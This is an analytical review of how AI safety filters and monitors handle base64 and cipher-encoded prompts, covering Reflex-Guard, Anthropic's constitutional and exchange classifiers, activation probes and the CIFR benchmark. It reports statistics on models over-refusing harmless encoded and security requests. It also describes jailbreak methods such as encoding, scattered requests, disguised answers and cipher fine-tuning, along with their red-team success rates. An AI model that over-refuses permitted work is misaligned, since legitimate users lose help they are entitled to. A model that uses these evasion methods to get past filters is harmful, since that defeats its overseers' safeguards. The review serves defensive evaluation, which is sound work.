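An operator could avoid these judgements by refusing everything in code. Tests that contain only harmful prompts make this look like excellent safety. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, added the missing comparison for four small open models. They replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets and put the text inside a template that announced the encoding. All four models then refused between 91% and 99% of harmful prompts, but their treatment of harmless prompts varied widely:

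| Model | Harmless prompts refused, plain | Harmless prompts refused, encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 30% |

Llama refused harmful and harmless encoded prompts equally often. It also refused 83% of harmless prompts when the template surrounded plain text, so the encoding was not the main cause. Training can reduce the problem without removing it. Between the first and last stages of Tülu 3's published safety training, refusals of harmless encoded prompts fell from 79% to 48%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 99% to 94%.

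Anthropic warns people who use Claude Sonnet 4.5 through its programming interface that base64, hexadecimal and git commit hashes can set off its safety filters, and advises them to leave such content out where they can. It gives chat users the same warning. A commit hash is the label that git, a program for tracking code changes, gives each saved version. Programmers may need to include one when asking about an error. It contains no hidden message, so decoding it would not help a filter judge the request.

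Some scanners raise fairly few false alarms. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a scanner for files that give coding agents extra instructions. The scanner flagged an average of 17 out of 1,500 harmless files (1.13%), about 13 of them because of base64 in code examples and documentation. That rate is tolerable if a person can quickly dismiss the warning, but less so if each warning stops the agent's work.

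Security staff and students have a harder time because their legitimate work involves the same material as an attack. Attackers often encode commands to hide them, and analysts have to work out what those commands do. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a field study of 45 analysts at one organisation found that 31% of their 3,090 queries to GPT-4 concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands. The survey gives no figure for how many of the commands were encoded, but a model that refused all encoded text could not help with any that were.

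In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% and GPT-4o 10.2%, counting deflections and uselessly vague answers as refusals. Across the models tested, the refusal rate for malware analysis was 34.3%. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The requests were not specifically encoded, so the figures show what happens when models judge security work by its resemblance to an attack. Banning encoded text would add to those refusals.

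### How far the results apply in late 2026

All five models in Maskey and colleagues' evaluation date from 2024, and their trouble with harder ciphers no longer reflects what current models can do. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested models including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 on real cryptographic designs. The models solved a large majority of the tasks in its first tier, which uses designs with known practical weaknesses. *Base64Bench* also found models very good at reading and writing base64. A small filter that reads only plain language therefore misses more of what the main model can understand than it would have in 2024. Wei and colleagues had warned of this problem, arguing that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

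*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its output instead of mainly deciding whether to refuse a prompt. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. An unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. This should favour decrypting a harmful question but withholding a harmful answer, as Maskey and colleagues wanted. Their test would have to be repeated on GPT-5 or a successor to confirm this.

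Recent evidence on refusals is mixed and does not specifically concern ciphers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, though it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. In security work, *CyberDualEval* (2026) found that five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request for code that would demonstrate or exploit a flaw, even the lower-risk ones. They helped with 37.6% to 72.4% of acceptable requests.

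The percentages for bare models are an even weaker guide to how complete products behave. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Claude Fable 5, describes classifiers that screened each prompt before the model received it. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log. Anyone who repeated the 2025 evaluation in Claude Code would have to search that log to find out which model had decrypted the text.

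## Reflex-Guard: decoding base64 before classifying a prompt

A filter that reads only plain language can check encoded text if another program decodes it first. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, August 2026) describes a prompt filter that works this way. It is the closest AI counterpart to a spam filter that decodes a message before applying its rules.

Reflex-Guard is designed mainly for speed. Safety classifiers built on large language models often need a quarter of a second or more per prompt, which is slow for a voice assistant. With Reflex-Guard's three fastest classifiers, the median time is about 41 to 53 milliseconds. Reflex-Guard also runs on the operator's own machine, whereas online moderation services require the operator to send users' prompts to another company.

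### From prompt to verdict

The program first searches the prompt for base64, using patterns that describe which characters to look for. It decodes what it finds and adds the word DECODED. If a company forbids its chatbot to give out bread recipes, the step works roughly like this:

```
received   Please answer: SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=
decoded    Please answer: DECODED How do I bake bread?
```

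The same step checks for two other disguises but leaves them in the text. One is GCG, a string of noise that an optimisation program found to weaken a model's refusals. The other is DrAttack, which puts a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame. Together, the three checks add less than 0.1 milliseconds.

A small language model with 33 million parameters, bge-small-en-v1.5, then turns each token of the text into a list of 384 numbers. Reflex-Guard averages these lists and scales the result to a length of one. The resulting list, called an embedding, represents the text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers whether they are long or short. Computing the embedding takes about 35 milliseconds, most of the total time.

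Finally, a classifier turns the 384 numbers into a harm probability. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven classifiers. The simplest, logistic regression, multiplies each number x by a weight w learned in training, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the sum z into a probability p:

```
z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₃₈₄x₃₈₄ + b
p = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

A sum of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Reflex-Guard blocks the prompt if the probability is at least 0.25, which means a sum of about -1.1 or higher. The base64 test used a different classifier, HistGradientBoosting, which had the highest recall. It combines the results of many small decision trees instead of taking one weighted sum, but the threshold works the same way.

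The classifier receives 384 numbers from the embedding model instead of the prompt's words. If the embedding model can't decode base64, those numbers carry little of the prompt's meaning, and no choice of classifier weights can recover what is missing. Ahmed and colleagues found that encoded prompts looked similar to harmless ones at this stage.

### The training and test sets

Half of the 26,000 training prompts were harmful ones from a collection that Anthropic made by asking people to provoke bad answers. The other half were ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing chatbots. The test set had 4,568 prompts, with 2,000 more from AlpacaEval and 2,568 harmful ones from three other sources, including known jailbreaks and questions in Bengali. HistGradientBoosting caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts (its recall), and 95.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful (its precision).

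The published results don't quite fit that test set, in which 56% of the prompts are harmful. The accuracy, precision and recall figures are consistent with one another only if about 51% of the prompts were harmful, as in the whole collection of 30,568. The results may come from a random sample of that collection. If so, the training data included prompts from the same three sources, and the 95.9% is a weaker guide to how the filter handles unfamiliar prompts.

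### A hundred encoded prompts

A separate base64 test used 100 harmful prompts. Without the preprocessing step, the filter caught 7, and the mean harm probability across all 100 was 0.09. With it, the filter caught all 100 and the mean rose to 0.63. These scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so few can have been near the threshold of 0.25.

Other classifiers without a decoder do just as badly. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard 100 harmful prompts encoded in base64, and neither blocked any.

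A perfect score on 100 prompts doesn't prove that the filter never misses. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching 100 prompts in a row is (1 - m)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

```
(1 - m)^100 = 0.05
m = 1 - 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03
```

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or 300 of every 10,000 such prompts. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the filter would have to catch about 3,000 prompts without a miss.

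Even the 3% limit assumes that the 100 prompts are a random sample of those the filter will receive. Ahmed and colleagues don't say where the 100 came from. If some came from the training data, the decoder would have turned them back into text the classifier had already been trained to flag. People who want to get past a filter also choose their prompts and will repeat whatever works.

### Four letters are not enough

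A prompt has no header naming its encoding, so Reflex-Guard has to recognize base64 from the text itself. The published test counts a prompt as containing base64 if any four characters in a row come from the base64 alphabet, so any English word of at least four letters meets this condition.

The word "bake" is valid base64 and decodes to the letter m followed by two unreadable bytes. A program that applied the published test literally would decode words like this and damage almost every prompt it received. The filter performed well on plain prompts, which suggests that either the actual code is stricter or those evaluations skipped the decoding step.

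A minimum length removes most false matches, but not all. "Responsibilities" has 16 letters, which makes four complete base64 blocks. A git commit hash usually has 40 characters, all of them in the base64 alphabet. File paths also match, because the alphabet includes the slash.

The detector therefore also has to check whether the decoded result is readable. The lowercase word "responsibilities", for example, decodes to bytes that begin with AD in hexadecimal. No UTF-8 character can start with that byte, so the program can reject the match and leave the word alone. Random strings rarely pass a check for printable ASCII. Sixteen random base64 characters decode to 12 bytes, and the chance that all 12 are printable is about seven in a million. But that check would also reject encoded Russian and Chinese, so the detector has to accept any valid UTF-8.

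Both checks can make the filter miss encoded content. The word "bread" takes only eight characters in base64 (YnJlYWQ=), so a minimum length of 16 would leave it encoded. The readability check fails on data compressed before encoding, because compressed data looks random. *CASHEWS* (2026) gives an example from a program that prepares software packages for inspection by a language model. The program decodes in a loop, but it skipped a compressed base64 string in one malicious package because the decoded result was not program code.

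The program then shortened the string it could not decode, and the inspecting model's score for the package rose from 0.3 to 0.9. One package is little evidence, but the long string had apparently made the model less likely to detect the suspicious code around it. A prompt filter could also shorten base64 it can't decode, as long as it records that it did not inspect that part of the prompt.

Encoded text is easier to find when the filter searches for a specific kind of content. OpenAI's *Contains PII*, the documentation for a tool that removes personal data from prompts, describes an option, off by default, to search base64, hexadecimal and URL-encoded text for items such as email addresses. An email address has a strict form, so a random string will hardly ever decode to one. The tool replaces an encoded address with a label ending in ENCODED, which keeps the same information as Reflex-Guard's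 marker.

Another safeguard is to keep the original text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter that decodes seven kinds of encoding and then applies each of its 93 patterns to four versions of the input, including the original. If the decoder mistakes a word for base64, the original version still contains that word. This resembles Chen's proposal to scan every reading of an ambiguous email and has the same drawback, since each extra version adds another chance of a false match.

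### Harmless base64

Ahmed and colleagues report no test with harmless text in base64, so the classifier may have reached its perfect score by relying on the decoded text or on the word DECODED, which the program had added to all 100 prompts. The training data apparently contained no encoded prompts, so the classifier could not have learned that the marker can also appear in front of harmless text.

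The first explanation is more likely, because the classifier also did well on plain harmful prompts. But a test that contains only harmful prompts can't rule out the second. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a defence's false-positive rate on plain prompts doesn't show what its rate is on encoded ones.

In an earlier system, *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3 and raised its recall on harmful base64 prompts from 2.55% to 98.74%. But they also trained the classifier further on 940 jailbreak prompts, all labelled unsafe. With that training and no decoder, it caught about 92% of prompts across ten types of jailbreak.

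Three of the ten types disguised the text by encoding it in base64, shifting each letter along the alphabet, or translating it into Zulu. To reach 92% overall, the classifier must have caught more than 70% of the disguised prompts on average, even if it caught every prompt of the other seven types. But Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, the model Llama Guard 3 is built on, could not read base64. So at least some of the improvement probably came from learning to flag text that looks encoded.

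A classifier that had learned this would also flag a programmer's harmless base64. Yang and colleagues' tests could not show whether it did, because their 2,000 safe prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests, and the paper doesn't describe encoding any of them.

The missing test would take little work, since Ahmed and colleagues already had 2,000 harmless prompts and could convert them all to base64 with a few lines of code. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, shows what a balanced test could look like. Its list of risks pairs a base64 string that hides an instruction to the model with a request to decode and display another string, which decodes to "Hello World". A filter that blocks the first and allows the second must be responding to more than the encoding.

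### Other encodings and repeated encoding

Reflex-Guard decodes only base64. Ahmed and colleagues mention hexadecimal and ROT13 (a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet) as other ways of hiding text from filters, but they tested neither. They also didn't test text encoded twice, which can appear in prompts because MIME's ban on nested encodings doesn't apply to them. The first pass would turn such text into another base64 string, and the paper describes only one pass.

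*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports similar gaps in a scanner for AI payment agents. Without a separate decoder, the scanner detected look-alike letters, zero-width characters and the wide letters of East Asian typography, but missed instructions in base64 and in the percent-encoding used in web addresses. The paper's remedy for both is to decode the text before scanning it. The tests did not cover combinations, such as compressed data in base64.

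Each new decoder also adds time. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, decoding base64 added 0.2 milliseconds to a check that already took 333. Decoding the letter-shift cipher added 37 milliseconds, because the program had to try up to 25 shifts and run a language detector on each result to see whether it was English. A cipher with more possible keys would take longer. A filter has time to undo a few common encodings this way, but not every cipher that a capable model might work out.

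### 54,000 false alarms per million

Ahmed and colleagues report that logistic regression wrongly flags 5.4% of harmless prompts at the default threshold, or 54,000 per million. If a million harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones arrived, the filter would catch about 947 of the harmful ones at its reported recall of 94.7%, but 98% of all the prompts it flagged would be harmless. Its reported precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, was as high as 93.6% only because about half of the test prompts were harmful.

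The true false-positive rate may be higher. The precision and recall reported for logistic regression imply a rate of at least 6.6%, or 66,000 wrongly flagged prompts per million harmless ones. The rate for harmless prompts that contain base64 is unknown.

Ahmed and colleagues also write that none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, which is harder to believe. If so, the filter would have raised no false alarms at its default threshold of 0.25, but HistGradientBoosting's precision of 95.2% means that it must have flagged about 100 harmless prompts.

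The Reflex-Guard paper argues for a lower threshold. At 0.25, the filter caught none of 60 DrAttack prompts. At 0.03, it reportedly caught all 60 without flagging any harmless prompts. But the paper also puts most of the DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, too low to be caught even at 0.03, which contradicts the result used to justify the lower threshold. An operator should measure the false alarms at 0.03 before using it.

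Ahmed and colleagues suggest having a person or a slower model review prompts that score close to the threshold. People could not review tens of thousands of prompts per million, but a model could. Llama Guard 2 takes 255 milliseconds per prompt, according to earlier work that Ahmed and colleagues cite. At that speed, it would check all 54,000 wrongly flagged prompts in just under four hours, compared with about 71 hours for the whole million. The second model would also need the decoded text.

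## Anthropic's classifiers that read question and answer together

Reflex-Guard checks only prompts, but Anthropic has published two designs that also check answers. In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer. The 2026 design replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. Neither paper describes a separate decoding step. The classifiers are language models that learn to recognise disguised text from training examples.

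### Written rules and invented examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to stop universal jailbreaks in the domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that someone without expert knowledge would need correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions to make such a weapon. A jailbreak that works on one question is therefore much less dangerous than one that works on nearly all of them.

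Their method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English for which content is allowed. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes prompts of both kinds and answers them. This produces labelled examples, which the developers can regenerate whenever they change a rule.

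Sharma and colleagues then multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them as known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination. Each copy keeps the original's label because translating a threat, for example, doesn't make it harmless. This is the reverse of normalisation, since the developers added the many forms to the training data so that the classifier would learn them all. How well this works on a new disguise depends on how closely that disguise resembles those in the training data. Outsiders can't check the full list of disguises because the paper omits some details for security.

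After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software cuts the answer off. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

The output classifier sees only the answer, and Sharma and colleagues knew this left a gap. They trained the input classifier to block harmful prompts, prompts that try to set up a coded conversation, and prompts that would make the answer impossible to understand on its own. This is a form of failing closed, because it blocks in advance exchanges that the output classifier could not inspect.

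Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on its developer's behalf. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

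The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version blocked more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the later work, adds that participants in a bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

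### Why an answer may need its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in further tests, people could get past the two classifiers by scattering a harmful request through a longer prompt or by having the model disguise its answer.

Some of the disguised answers made sense only when read with the prompt, as can happen in ordinary conversation. Suppose the chatbot that isn't allowed to give out bread recipes writes "Forty minutes, then let it cool on a rack." That could be about a loaf, a cake or a tray of biscuits, so no classifier, however capable, can tell that the answer breaks the rule without also reading the question, "How long do I bake bread?"

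Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguises, including base64, can be understood without the prompt. A classifier that can read base64 can therefore judge a base64 answer alone. If it can't, the prompt shows at most that the user asked for an encoded answer. But when the prompt sets out the code, it serves as the key to the answer, and the 2025 output classifier never received the prompt.

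Coverage equivalence therefore requires an AI filter to have access to the same text as the model and to be able to read it as the model does. Llama Guard lacked that ability in the cipher tests. An exchange classifier has access to both the question and the answer, but it may not be able to read them when they are encoded.

### How the exchange classifier works

The exchange classifier first evaluates the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. As the model writes its answer, the classifier evaluates each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. Reprocessing the whole conversation for every batch would be slow, so the software stores its computations for the prompt and reuses them.

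Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier, built on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked well when they gave it the answer as well as the question. They suggest this is because when a model starts to reassemble a scattered request, the text often resembles the ciphers that the classifier had already learned to block. A request that looked harmless in the prompt can therefore become detectable a few lines into the answer.

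The classifier that read question and answer together raised the cost of the safeguards by about half, because it was the size of Haiku and ran on every answer, while the old output classifier was a smaller model.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce that computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks everything and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first one flags. Ahmed and colleagues had suggested something similar for Reflex-Guard's borderline scores.

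The first classifier in the cascade was about a third the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If checking one exchange with the large classifier costs 1 unit, the sum for 100 exchanges is:

```
small classifier on all 100      100 × 1/3  =  33.3
large classifier on 10            10 × 1    =  10.0
total                                          43.3
large classifier on all 100      100 × 1    = 100.0
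```

The small classifier thus accounts for 77% of the compute, as the paper reports. The complete cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a newer large classifier and more efficient software would have reduced compute by a factor of 3 anyway.

A false alarm from the small classifier causes at most a short delay for the user, since the large one makes the final decision. The small classifier can therefore flag exchanges far more readily than a filter that refuses requests directly. But the large classifier checks only what the small one flags, so it can't catch a harmful exchange that the small one misses. If the small classifier flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the large one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90% overall. Encoded text makes this worse, because the small classifier is less likely to be able to read it. Cunningham and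 colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their own earlier tests, which protects against disguises like those they had already seen.

In the final system, the first check is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads Claude's internal numerical states instead of the text. The probe adds almost no computation, because Claude computes those states anyway. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system judged those exchanges by combining both scores with nearly equal weight.

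### Thirteen vulnerabilities, then two

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed all four designs with eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives their counts, the rates per million queries and 95% intervals calculated from the counts. Costs are relative to the old pair of classifiers.

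| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

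The exchange classifier had less than half the old design's rate, but the difference rests on only two findings. The intervals treat each count as a number of rare, independent events (a Poisson count). Someone who observes 13 such events can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the expected number was as low as 6.9 or as high as 22.2. For 2 events the limits are 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries in millions gives:

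```
separate classifiers    6.9 / 0.695 = 10     22.2 / 0.695 = 32
exchange classifier     0.24 / 0.226 = 1      7.2 / 0.226 = 32
```

Rounded to the nearest whole number, the second interval contains all of the first. Intervals can overlap even when two rates really differ, so the counts are worth comparing directly. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the 921,000 queries sent to the two designs. If both designs were equally strong, we would expect it to have about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities, and it would have 2 or fewer by chance about one time in four.

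The evidence of improvement is better for the newer designs as a group. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or about 8 per million. If they were no stronger than the old design, a result at least this good would occur about one time in 22.

Even this calculation is generous, because the queries weren't independent. One person may send thousands of them while refining a single idea. The campaigns also used different models, with the old classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarding Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two campaigns, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the marking schemes, and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The samples should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, while the lower rewards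 may have discouraged people from reporting the less general ones.

The time attacks took also suggests that the exchange classifier was harder to defeat, though this evidence too rests on few cases. Four of the 13 attacks on the old design got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail, after an average of 27 hours by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

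### Experts outside the bounty programme

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

This matters more than the small differences between the rates. A rate per million queries measures how often a crowd of paid volunteers succeeds, but someone needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then share it with anyone. A well-funded group with its own software is also more like the experts than the volunteers. The cascade probably makes attacks slower and more expensive, which gives the company more time to notice them. But given the footnote, the zero from the bounty programme doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak existed.

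Participants spent about 1,700 hours testing the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues thank British and American government institutes for testing versions of the system, but report no separate result from government experts for the final one. They also warn that faults in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, as the 128 extra tokens did in the earlier test.

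### The price of the final system

The final system uses 3.5% as much computation as the old design. According to Anthropic, it would add roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. This reduction makes it practical to check every exchange.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The system ran in "shadow" mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the paper's own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system's low compute use also came partly from refusing more requests than the cascade did, about 500 per million instead of 360.

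Even so, 500 per million is far below Reflex-Guard's 54,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Reflex-Guard screens for every kind of harm and Anthropic's system for a few kinds of weapon. Most Claude users never ask about anything close to those subjects, so the refusals must mainly affect those who do, such as chemists and biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They give no refusal rate for harmless encoded text.

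### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request and its answer also makes the model less able to help. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of them right. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one of the methods that had got past the old classifiers and to 49% with another.

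Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. If Opus 4 guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, its scores imply that it knew about 66% of the answers normally, and 10% and 32% under the two disguises. A person who got past the filter with the more damaging method would have received answers hardly better than guesses. Someone without training in chemistry could not tell which answers were right, and Sharma and colleagues consider reliable answers necessary for serious harm.

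Defenders can't count on this loss, though. The gap between 32.3% and 49% shows how much it varies by method, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. With both methods they measured, the answers could be understood without the prompt, so the test didn't measure the loss from the disguises that the exchange classifier was meant to catch. Opus 4 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may lose less ability when working with disguised text.

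### A weaker model for flagged requests

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model that it had previously considered too dangerous for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), only a handful of organisations had access to that model less than three months earlier. Fable 5's safeguards sent flagged prompts about hacking and biology to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, although the same model without these safeguards scored far higher.

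This kind of fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to flag much more than if every flag meant a refusal. At first, the classifiers flagged almost everything in biology. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter who asked "What is protein?" got the weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal response.

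Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how the company narrowed the filter. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Rewriting the rules took several weeks, so the method is fairly flexible, as Sharma and colleagues had intended. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but publishes no recall figure for it.

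In the same announcement, Anthropic explained that it had started with such a broad filter because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the classifiers improved. By November, it had instead paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, as its chief executive disclosed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei writes that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

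The essay also announced a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that neither decision affects the models already on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

The quoted passage doesn't say what the classifiers missed, so there is no reason to assume that encoded requests caused the pause. But encoded text shows why a broad filter with a fallback can't always replace a better classifier. A filter that can't read a request doesn't trigger the fallback, however broad its rules are.

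## Monitors that read the model's internal activations

To answer a question written in base64, a model must extract the question's meaning. Some trace of that meaning should therefore exist in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and writing an answer, even if the plain-language version never appears as text. A monitor that reads these activations needs no decoder because the model has already decoded the question. In principle, the monitor can cover every encoding that the model can decode, including ones nobody has thought to list. An email filter would have the same advantage if it could inspect the recipient's mail program just after the program decoded a message.

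A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) examined these lists in an open model they had trained to write its reasoning in ROT13, a cipher that turns "bread" into "oernq". They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's numbers directly into the word they most nearly represent. In the later middle layers, this tended to be the English translation of the word the model was writing in cipher. Without any information about the cipher, a small language model could then turn these words into readable paragraphs that matched much of the original reasoning.

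This is good evidence for the general idea, though it concerns text that a model writes rather than text it receives. Fang and Marks also warn that their light retraining may have left most of the model's original English processing in place. A code that emerged during long training might not have such a simple link to English.

### A probe with three numbers

The simplest activation probe is a linear probe. It uses the same formula as the logistic regression in Reflex-Guard, but its numbers come from the model that will answer the prompt, not from a separate small model. With three activations x, three learned weights w and a constant b, the score is:

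```
z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b
```

As in Reflex-Guard, the score then becomes a probability of harm p, with zero giving 0.5.

Take the company that forbids its chatbot to give out bread recipes, and suppose that training has produced the weights 2, -1 and 0 and the constant -1. The activations below are invented:

```
prompt            x₁    x₂    x₃      z      p
bread, plain      1.5   0.5   0.1    1.5   0.82
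bread, base64     1.2   0.4   2.0    1.0   0.73
rice, plain       0.2   0.6   0.1   -1.2   0.23
rice, base64      0.3   0.5   2.0   -0.9   0.29
```

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags both questions about bread and neither question about rice. The third number mostly reflects whether the prompt is encoded, and it has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the score.

That weight depends on the training data. If every base64 prompt in the training data had been about bread, the third number would have been a useful clue, and training might have given it a weight of 1. The base64 question about rice would then score 1.1 (a probability of 0.75) instead of -0.9, and the probe would flag it. A test with no harmless base64 prompts would not reveal this mistake.

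### The CIFR benchmark

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the customer supplies. A customer can abuse this service to produce a model that refuses harmful questions in plain English but answers them in a cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to test safeguards against this.

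Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned versions of one open model, Llama 3.1 70B. Six were harmless, for uses such as general conversation and questions about proteins, and another 57 each covered one subject of a standard knowledge test. Seven were harmful, each with its own cipher. The researchers used four of the ciphers to train the probe and kept the other three for testing. Two of the test ciphers were related to ciphers in the training data, and one came from a new family. None of the test prompts had appeared in training.

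They compared three monitors that work while the model is in use:

- A trusted model, in this case a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024, reads the exchange. The customer has not tampered with it, but it has not learned the customer's cipher.
- The fine-tuned model judges the prompt itself. It knows the cipher, but the customer trained it and could have trained it to give false verdicts.
- A linear probe reads the fine-tuned model's activations at the last token of the text, in layer 32.

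The table gives the share of harmful ciphered prompts that each monitor caught, and its accuracy on the harmless fine-tunes:

| Monitor | Four ciphers used in training | Unseen, related (1) | Unseen, related (2) | Unseen, new family | Harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | 45.8–100% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 87.4–99.9% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% | 86.0–99.9% |
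| Probe | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6–100% |

Youstra and colleagues report more than 99% accuracy for the probe. Its average over the seven ciphers was 99.4%, and it exceeded 99% on two of the three unseen ciphers. On the third it did not, and both rival monitors did better. An attacker can choose the cipher, so a monitor's worst score matters more than its average. The probe's main advantage is that it had no bad result, whereas the trusted model scored as low as 45.8%. Youstra and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation service, which caught 0.2% of the prompts in one cipher and none in the other six.

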